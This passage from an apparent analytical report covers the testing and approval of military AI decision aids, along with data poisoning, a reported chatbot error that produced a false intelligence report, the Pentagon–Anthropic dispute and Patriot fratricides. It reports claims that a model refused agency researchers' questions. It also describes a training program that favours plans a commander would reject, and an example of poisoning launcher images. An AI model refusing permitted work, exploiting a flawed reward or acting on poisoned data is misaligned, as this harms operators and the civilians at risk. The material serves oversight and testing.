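The trials must also be independent. The 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 covered only about 20 problems, and a program that misinterprets a problem may get all 300 solutions to it wrong. If a tool handled all 20 problems without a failure, that would support only the claim that its failure rate on new problems of the same kind is below 14 per cent. Likewise, 300 cases handled by one crew are not independent trials, since another crew may use the machine differently. Kott and colleagues describe an Army experiment in which one team of eight officers planned by hand and another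 used decision aids, including CADET. The experiment found no sign that the aids encouraged "cookbook" planning, but with only one team of each kind, differences between the officers could easily have hidden an effect.

Comparing two arrangements takes more cases than many people expect. If the machine alone is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer and machine together are right 95 per cent of the time, testers need about 430 cases per arrangement for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They can use fewer if they test both arrangements on the same cases.

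The limit applies only to the mixture of cases in the test, however many trials there are. Suppose 10 of the 300 cases involved jamming and the machine handled them all. Those 10 successes support only the claim that the failure rate under jamming is below 26 per cent. An enemy who has a jammer will use it, so the lower overall limit is a poor guide to how the machine will perform against that enemy.

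### Where simulation helps and misleads

A simulator can supply thousands of cases that a force could never stage. Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit note in *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making* that simulation can be safer, cheaper and faster than testing in the field, and that extensive experiments during a real operation might be unethical. Testers can also rerun a simulated raid, changing only the weather or the enemy's tactics, to see which change causes a failure.

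All this depends on how well the simulator models the world. A missile's flight follows known physical laws, and engineers can check their predictions against test shots. An enemy commander's next move is much harder to predict. The conference paper *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models that are not based on physics have ever been adequately validated.

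The Army's programme for modernising its command systems, Next Generation Command and Control, calls for a built-in simulation tool. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype for junior leaders who plan small-unit operations. A leader draws a route in planning software, and a simulated squad follows it through a copy of a training village in California. The prototype does not represent drones, artillery, weather or soldiers scouting ahead, so it might show a plan failing when a scout would have saved it, or succeeding when enemy artillery would have stopped it.

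The prototype also trains a program to find its own plans by trial and error. The program gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and loses 5 points if its own squad is destroyed and 0.5 for each soldier killed. With ten soldiers on each side, a plan that kills every enemy but loses nine soldiers scores about 5 points, ignoring small adjustments for movement, while one in which the squad holds back and loses nobody scores about 0. A commander might well disagree with that ranking, and longer training would only make the program better at finding plans that score well by it. Corbett has yet to run a study with human users, which will examine how much time and mental effort the tool saves them.

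Running a simulation more times does not correct for conditions it leaves out. Suppose a weapon-matching program fails in 0.1 per cent of clear-weather cases and 30 per cent of cloudy ones, and one day in five is cloudy. Its overall failure rate is about 6 per cent. A simulator without clouds would give an estimate of 0.1 per cent, and a million runs would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

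Testers can look for such gaps by comparing some of the simulator's predictions with live trials. If the simulator predicts failures in 2 per cent of cases and 5 of 30 live trials fail, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because five or more failures would occur only about 3 times in 10,000 if it were correct. Thirty trials are far too few to prove that a system is safe, but they can be enough to show that testers should not trust the simulator. The live trials should include conditions that the simulator handles crudely or leaves out.

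### Evidence a buyer should demand

Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to consider a system's scope, its data and how it interacts with its users. The checklist below adds the comparisons and numbers that a buyer needs. Savings in staff, such as those in the Army's Scarlet Dragon comparison discussed later under targeting, are separate from accuracy.

| Evidence to demand | What not to accept in its place |
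|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone, the machine alone and both together, on the same cases | The best machine's score beside a typical person's |
| Trials with the kind of officers who will use the system, at a realistic workload | Trials with the developer's staff, or with crews new to the task |
| Time from the first report to a checked decision | Time the machine takes to produce an answer |
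| Misses and false alarms counted separately, with how often officers accepted wrong advice and refused correct advice | One overall accuracy figure |
| Separate results for ordinary, rare, degraded and deceptive cases, including some that the developer had never seen | An average dominated by ordinary cases |
| The number of independent cases, the number of failures and the failure rate they can rule out | "No errors observed" |
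| Written criteria, and judges who do not know which plans came from the machine | "Viable", without a definition or a named judge |
| A second test of the winning product on new cases | The top score in a contest between several products |
| For language models, repeated runs with different wordings | A single demonstration |
| A test of the whole chain, from sensor data to final order | Separate scores for each tool |
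| A list of what the simulator leaves out, and live trials that check its predictions | A larger number of simulated runs |
| A record of how people prepared the data, and who will do this in the field | Results on data that the developer cleaned by hand |
| The exact version and settings tested, and the tasks the tests covered | Results from an earlier version or a different task |

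## Approving the system and keeping it reliable in service

Even a system that tests well needs approval from someone with authority before a commander may use it. The approval covers particular tasks and conditions, within limits set by law. It is based on tests of one version of the software, with one set of data and one group of crews, and all of these change once the system enters service.

### What the law asks of the person who decides

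The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on people. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only those targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The principle of precautions requires every feasible measure to reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target. The officer at the airfield therefore needs good grounds for believing an aircraft is hostile. He must also consider where the wreckage will fall and telephone air traffic control if there is time.

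Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by how the attack turned out. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces this standard to the Nuremberg trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic. The tribunal held that the destruction he ordered was not criminal because he had acted on his judgement and the information he had. In a later case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

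Test results are part of that information. In the earlier peacetime example, only 30 per cent of the flags that passed both the machine and the officer were correct. A commander who knows this can hardly claim that the two checks alone gave him good grounds to fire. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. They add that a commander with reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it, even if his superiors have told him to continue.

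Trabucco and Larsen predict that decision-support software will raise the standard of certainty that people demand. They say commanders might respond by checking targets more slowly or by trusting the software too much. Nobody has yet measured which happens more often.

### Whether the software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. A new missile clearly needs a review, but states disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets for the missile needs one too.

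The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, whose argument Trabucco and Larsen summarise, proposes four criteria for deciding. A reviewer should ask whether the software could make it harder for the state to obey the law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it gives commanders something to act on and not just information, and whether its intended use contributes to harm on the battlefield. The airfield's identification program meets all four, because a wrong "hostile" label can lead directly to an airliner being shot down. A program that schedules spare-parts deliveries probably does not meet the last one.

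Trabucco and Larsen reply that military systems already undergo extensive testing before they are bought, and that a state could add a legal review designed for software. This would work if states did add the review. Ordinary acceptance tests check whether a program performs as promised, and a program can pass them while encouraging its users to skip a precaution that the law requires. Trabucco and Larsen concede that software without a formal weapons review may get less legal scrutiny, and that much of the buying process is closed to the public. The safer course is to review any program that meets the four criteria, whatever its legal category.

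The main U.S. policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the defence department last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for certain autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this approval, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption could cover the battery's automatic mode against fast missiles.

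The directive applies only to weapons, so a program at headquarters that recommends targets appears to fall outside it, even if officers accept every recommendation. Commitments about nuclear weapons are separate and are discussed later under nuclear warning. The department set out in 2026 to remove what it considers bureaucratic obstacles to AI, so a programme office should check which version of the directive is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

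### Caution and speed

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* presents the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, alongside a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC accepts that decision-support software can help commanders meet their duty to consider all available information. But it holds that people must make the legal determinations, and it worries that complex software may leave them unable to do so. When one program merges many steps that people used to carry out separately, the officer becomes what the ICRC calls a human "rubber stamp", able to do little except decide whether to trust the final answer.

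The ICRC is most concerned about learned models, because they can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate and because enemy deception can quickly make their training data obsolete. It doubts that a commander could meet the legal duty by relying on one program's output alone. It wants users to be able to challenge an output and check it against another source, and to have time to think. Slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties.

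The U.S. defence department is more worried about moving too slowly. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the department's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 orders it to put leading American models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at all levels of secrecy. Announcing the memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, citing CNN, reports that officials argue that faster decisions win battles, and that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China or another adversary that could stay ahead.

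The two positions conflict less if the time is saved in processing rather than in checking. Suppose a staff needs 30 minutes to analyse a target and 10 to check the analysis. Software that cuts the analysis to 5 minutes reduces the total from 40 minutes to 15 without shortening the check. Skipping the check as well would save another 10 minutes, but it would remove the only step in which a person might find that the analysis is wrong. In some battles those 10 minutes will matter, and then the commander should decide whether to skip the check.

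### What the approval file should record

An approval is easier to enforce if it names specific people, conditions and numbers. The table shows what a file might contain, using invented entries for the program that identifies aircraft at the airfield.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds each decision | The post, its deputy, and what happens if neither can be reached | The identification officer sets the label. The battery commander approves fire at aircraft. If he cannot be reached, the battery holds fire unless aircraft attack |
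| Permitted conditions | Task, place, period, working sensors and maximum workload | Peacetime traffic, with the radar and flight-plan feed both working and no more than 12 flags an hour for each officer |
| Tested error rates | Misses and false alarms for the officer, the program and both together, for each type of case | Together they missed 2 of 300 staged hostile aircraft, so the true rate is probably below about 2 per cent; under jamming they missed 1 of 40, so it could be as high as 11 per cent |
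| Logs | What the system must store, where, and for how long | Every label and every change to a label, with a copy outside the battery |
| End of the approval | A date, and the changes that cancel it earlier | Twelve months, or any new software version, new sensor or move to another airfield |

The second row limits workload because the tests measured officers who had enough time to do their job. An officer who receives 12 flags an hour and spends two minutes on each is busy 40 per cent of the time, and a flag waits slightly more than a minute on average. At 26 flags an hour, the error rates in the file would no longer describe his performance.

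A good log lets an investigator reconstruct what the officer knew. It should hold the data the program received, its version and settings, its answer, what the screen displayed, which other evidence the officer opened, what he decided, and the time of each step. The display matters because a program may have had a warning in its memory that never reached the screen. For a language model, the log also needs the full text of the question and any documents the software added to it, because the model may answer differently if someone repeats the question from memory. Storage limits rarely justify leaving any of this out. At 26 flags an hour and 5 megabytes each, a full day takes about 3 gigabytes.

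The same log shows whether officers actually review the labels. If an officer approves 95 per cent of them after looking at each for two seconds, and never opens the flight plan, his commander can find out before there is an accident.

### How reliability decays

| Cause | Warning sign | Response | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing data | Entries past their checking date; a feed that goes quiet | Mark every track that depends on the data; recheck the most dangerous entries first | Identify aircraft from a source outside the database, such as a fighter or a telephone call |
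| New terrain or tactics | Program and officer disagree more often, especially on one type of case | Suspend the approval for that type of case; collect examples and retest | Show organised data only, and let the officer identify the aircraft |
| Software update | New answers to old test cases | Try the update on a spare console; tell crews what has changed | Reinstall the previous version |
| Lost link | Tracks stop updating; a regular test message fails to arrive | Show the age of each track; apply the written orders for a lost link | Use the battery's own radar and voice radio; hold fire on aircraft unless they attack |
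| Poisoned data | Sources that usually agree begin to differ; the model fails secret test cases | Cut off the suspect source and remove everything that came from it | Return to an older model and to sensors the enemy could not have reached |
| Fading manual skill | Slower or less accurate work in drills without the program | Schedule more work by hand, including hard cases | Add officers or reduce the tracks each one handles |

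If the data is out of date, every later check can miss the error. If 2 per cent of buildings change their use each year, a database entry that nobody has checked for three years has about a 6 per cent chance of being wrong, however good the software that reads it. Military Times reports that outdated intelligence is a suspected factor in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, discussed later under targeting.

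New tactics are harder to notice because no single error proves that anything has changed. The airfield officer already identifies every tenth track by hand, and comparing his identifications with the program's can reveal a change. Suppose the two normally differ on 4 per cent of these tracks. Ten or more disagreements in 100 tracks would then occur by chance only about 7 times in 1,000, so ten is a sensible alarm level. If new tactics raise the rate to 12 per cent, about 77 per cent of such samples will reach that level. At 200 tracks a shift, collecting 100 comparisons takes five shifts, which is quick enough for a slow change in traffic but far too slow for a tactic the enemy first uses tonight. The comparison also misses any change that causes the officer and the program to make the same mistake, so the battery needs some tracks whose identity someone else has confirmed.

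An update can make a team worse even if it improves the program. Suppose the old version is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, nearly all of them involving low-flying aircraft, and the crew has learned to check those. The crew catches 8 of the errors and misses 2. The new version is wrong in only 6 cases, but they follow no pattern, and the crew catches 1 and misses 5. Testers who ran only the program would see an improvement, so each important update calls for a short trial with the crew. Ideally, testers should also sort the new errors by type, because if an update fixes 30 old errors and introduces 10 new ones, all 10 may occur under jamming.

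When a link fails, the last picture often stays on the screen and looks current. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 40 kilometres in 160 seconds. By then, an airliner or a bomber last seen on the airline route could be over the airfield. The display should show how old each position is and remove the label the program gave the aircraft once the data are too old to support it. The program should never gain authority automatically when a link is lost, because the enemy can jam the link.

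Data poisoning means planting false data so that a system learns or concludes the wrong thing. For example, an enemy could slip 200 photographs of missile launchers with white stripes, all labelled "bus", into a public collection that a supplier uses for training. The model may then learn to call any striped launcher a bus. Ordinary test photographs contain no striped launchers, so the model's test score barely changes. An enemy can also plant forged documents or images in the material the model analyses, without altering the model itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that a system becomes both more useful and more exposed to such attacks as it takes in more commercial and public data. Trabucco and Larsen warn that manipulated data could produce false recommendations to strike friendly forces or civilian areas.

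The ICRC notes that operators often cannot detect manipulation of these systems. Checking for it is therefore better left to a separate team. That team can keep test cases that neither the supplier nor the public has seen. It can also record where each item of training data came from, so that it can remove data from a bad source without discarding the rest.

There is less evidence on fading skill. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, an American business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". They did not measure what people could do after months with a machine, but an officer who stops checking also stops practising. The battery could run one quiet shift a month without displaying the program's answers. If the crew manages 20 tracks an hour by hand and normal traffic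 is 30, the battery learns before a power failure that its fallback needs extra officers. The Patriot crews discussed later under air defence had to keep up similar skills.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An input can also become less reliable without any visible change. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe such a case in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, U.S. forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and they prepared to board it.

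Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

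The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the other outlets repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Human analysts also misread manifests, and without a count of their errors, the case cannot show that AI made such reports less accurate overall.

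If the account is right, however, it shows where checks were missing. The officers who read the report saw a familiar format that had previously meant an analyst had examined the evidence, and they had no sign that this report was different. Even if ten officers had read it, they would all have been relying on a single source. Ships carrying nuclear weapons components are also so rare that, as with hostile aircraft in peacetime, most alarms about them could be false even if the chatbot seldom made mistakes. An alarm about a ship already under suspicion would be more likely to be true, but an analyst could easily forget to ask how much more likely.

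Officials caught the mistake and stopped the boarding, but a second analyst could have caught it before the report went out, when it would have wasted only an hour. A simple rule would require every report to identify which conclusions came from a model and which original documents a person has read. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable errors and warned that the U.S. military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Some experienced officials also told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly and that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools. If they are right, the rule will help only if commanders also give analysts time to read the original documents.

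### Dependence on one supplier

A model can become unavailable even if it works perfectly. The clearest example so far is the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. President Trump then declared that the federal government would stop using the company's tools. Within hours, U.S. forces used them in a major air attack on Iran, as The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic,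 Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported. The staff evidently could not replace the model that quickly during an operation.

On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and on 27 August a federal court in California blocked one of them. The law behind that decision concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, and the court found that Anthropic had no motive to do so. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

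On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarizes the department's case that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that the second law does not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it does. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

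Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought a rehearing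 likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, one ban remains in force and the courts have blocked the other.

A staff can lose the use of a model it relies on because the supplier's terms forbid a task, the model refuses it, or the staff's own government bans the supplier. The approval file should therefore include the terms of use, and a lawyer should compare them with the tasks the staff expects to perform. A contract that allows every lawful use removes the first risk, but the model may still refuse some tasks because of its training. Testers can estimate how often it would refuse by sending it realistic requests, and the earlier table of failures and trials shows how many they need to send.

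The Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal in February for Grok, SpaceXAI's model, and an arrangement in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. A second supplier helps only if the staff has already tested its model with the same crews and data. The second model may also share some of the first one's weaknesses, because companies train on much of the same public text.

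Losing a language model can greatly reduce a system's capacity even when there is a fallback. The U.S. military's Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them, Claude among them, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026). If Maven lost all its language models and returned to the old rate, one day's work would take five days. A headquarters can measure its own loss of capacity by switching the model off for a day during an exercise. It should then decide in advance which work to drop, because staff who try to keep up the faster pace by hand will probably drop the checks first.

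## Air defence: supervising a system that can fire by itself

A missile crew under attack cannot slow down the way a headquarters staff can when its software fails, so designers have to decide beforehand what the machine may do in the last few seconds. The U.S. Army has used such a design, the Patriot system, in combat. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and investigators later described in unusual detail how people and software had divided the work.

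### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery consists of launchers, a radar and a control station. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the battery's computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and trajectory, use these to distinguish aircraft from types of missile, and display the result as an icon. The battery also sends a coded challenge called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

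The classification works much like the expert-system rules described earlier. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the inputs. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) adds that a missing IFF reply counts towards a hostile classification.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the launch. The crew can also abort a missile in flight, which gives them a brief chance to correct a mistake.

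John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. No airliners or fighters fly that high, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace. Hawley's main criticism is that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, leaving the crew few points at which to influence an engagement.

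The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to direct each step. The Army came out of the war convinced that Patriot worked. President George H. W. Bush said it had destroyed 41 of 42 Scuds, but MIT Technology Review reports that a congressional investigation put the number at no more than 4 of 47. The trust in Patriot that crews had inherited by 2003 was therefore based partly on a doubtful success.

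By the five ratings used earlier for the airfield battery, automatic fire from Patriot appears easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against anti-radiation missiles. A ballistic missile leaves only seconds for a decision, and its speed and path are unlike an aircraft's. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, is harder to tell from an aircraft descending to land. Mistaking an aircraft for a missile could kill its crew, and the classification depends partly on a transponder that may be broken. A decision to fire on an apparent anti-radiation missile therefore needs a separate source of evidence, even if the battery has little time to consult one.

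### Three mistakes in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew's rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence found that they had followed the rules. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

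Sources disagree about how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, while The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, since the longest includes the interceptor's flight. With a minute, the crew might have been able to ask another unit about the track, which they could not have done in ten seconds.

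On 2 April, Patriot equipment reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. There was no missile, but a U.S. Navy F/A-18 was flying nearby. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. In Hawley's account, an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for the missile, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

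*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) gives a different account, based on press reports of the official investigation. In this account, two batteries and the command centre all thought they were detecting the same missile. They became more confident because their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch. The people in charge therefore meant to fire but had been misled, whereas in Hawley's account the officer did not realise that the order would fire a missile. A clearer launch control would address the problem Hawley describes, and a separate sensor would address the one Newdick describes.

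An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. U.S. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

In the third incident, an American F-16 mistook a Patriot radar for part of an enemy missile system and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. No change to Patriot's firing mode would have prevented this, because the misidentification happened in the aircraft.

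### Separating the causes

The table separates the main causes of the two shootdowns. Some remedies come from the investigators, and others follow from the earlier discussion of separate checks.

| Cause | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending Tornado fitted them | Narrower rules based on the missiles Iraq was known to have |
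| Identification equipment | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew could not see; the battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF | An IFF check after every take-off; a cockpit warning for every kind of failure |
| Isolated batteries | The Tornado battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery | A shared air picture; return routes that keep aircraft clear of the batteries |
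| Radar interference | Patriot equipment reported a missile that did not exist | Confirmation from a different kind of sensor |
| Training and trust | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | Practice with false alarms and unfamiliar situations |

In the Tornado case, the lack of an IFF reply helped to produce the missile label and then seemed to confirm it, so the crew's two signs of danger both depended on the same transponder. An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because it can also mean a broken transponder or a missing code. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

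The agreement between stations in the F/A-18 case may have been just as misleading. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The physicist Theodore Postol, cited in MIT Technology Review, suspected that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. The United States and its allies had deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, and the defence analyst John Pike told the magazine that the Army had never planned for so many to operate so close together. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report added little evidence, as in the earlier calculation of shared-cause errors.

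Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The Ministry of Defence is confident that a working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's destruction, but says only that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft. The Defense Science Board cautions that there is often too little data to identify the exact causes of such incidents.

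### Two engagements out of eleven

U.S. Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two (18 per cent) were fratricides, mistaken attacks on friendly forces.

With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent, even if the engagements were independent. They were also not quite comparable, because units changed their procedures after the first shootdown. Separating the engagements by the type of target reported is more informative. When Patriot reported a ballistic missile and a battery fired, there was a real missile in nine cases out of ten. U.S. batteries engaged only one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado.

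The 18 per cent also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only 2 per cent of their engagements would have been fratricides. The same crews and software would have looked much safer, although just as many friendly airmen would have died. The rate per coalition flight does not depend on the number of missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights.

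After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule did no harm. In a heavier attack, it could have prevented correct engagements as well as wrong ones.

### Operators who became supervisors

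In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains that earlier crews had operated their weapons directly, while Patriot crews increasingly supervised software that did much of the work. This left them with the problem Bainbridge had described, having to take over at the hardest moments with less practice than their predecessors.

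The Army had not prepared Patriot operators to supervise a system that could fire by itself. In his 2007 study, Hawley reports that training emphasised rote drills and that inexperienced people often held key positions. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Its developers assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but nobody had tested that assumption. A trial in which officers used the system, with some deliberately misleading tracks, could have tested it.

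Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. This can be true even in semi-automatic mode, if the crew authorises every engagement the software recommends. Hawley's evidence comes from real crews, commanders and tests, and the laboratory experiments on automation bias described earlier also make the conclusion plausible.

His laboratory then spent five years helping the Army correct the problem. Hawley describes the results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). One was a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, so crews could prepare a launcher without allowing it to fire. The laboratory also demonstrated a course in which experts coached crews through difficult situations, with good results. Units became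 able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the new way of teaching.

Better software did not prevent these mistakes either. During a 2006 test of an upgrade meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq, crews still made similar mistakes, and simulated fratricides were "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 study. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017 crews were learning to question the system's classifications, but their courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Crews kept making the old mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

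Hawley had a personal stake in his findings, since the shootdowns supported a warning about the automatic mode that he had given the Army in 1992. No group of better-trained crews fought under the same conditions, so his studies cannot show how many aircraft better training would have saved. Still, the Army's own inquiry also criticised the rote drills, and the Defense Science Board independently recommended giving operators more control. Hawley thinks automatic fire is necessary against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking everything.

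### Aegis and conditions set beforehand

The U.S. Navy's Aegis system defends ships with similar technology. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the two services use their systems. Aegis crews can switch on several sets of rules, called doctrines, separately or together. One sends IFF challenges within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. A fourth alerts the crew to threats they can engage manually. Under the most automatic one, Auto-Special, the system fires at any threat that meets set conditions unless someone stops it.

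As with the airfield battery's automatic mode, the commander makes the important choice before an attack, by setting the conditions under which the system will fire. The result depends on how well those conditions exclude friendly aircraft, as it did with Patriot. But the commander can set them for a particular place and threat, and has time to consider what else might meet them.

Kahn and colleagues also describe different habits in the two services. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment could fail, but it also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. A Navy crew that followed this advice would also have endangered a friendly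 aircraft with a dead transponder.

The comparison shows that similar machines can leave very different amounts of work to people, but not that the Navy's arrangement is safer. Ships and land batteries face different threats and traffic, and their crews differ in size and training. A fair comparison of safety would also require counts of the friendly aircraft each system tracked and the real attacks it stopped or missed, which a handful of famous accidents cannot provide.

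### The USS Vincennes

One of those accidents happened in July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone aboard, nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter.

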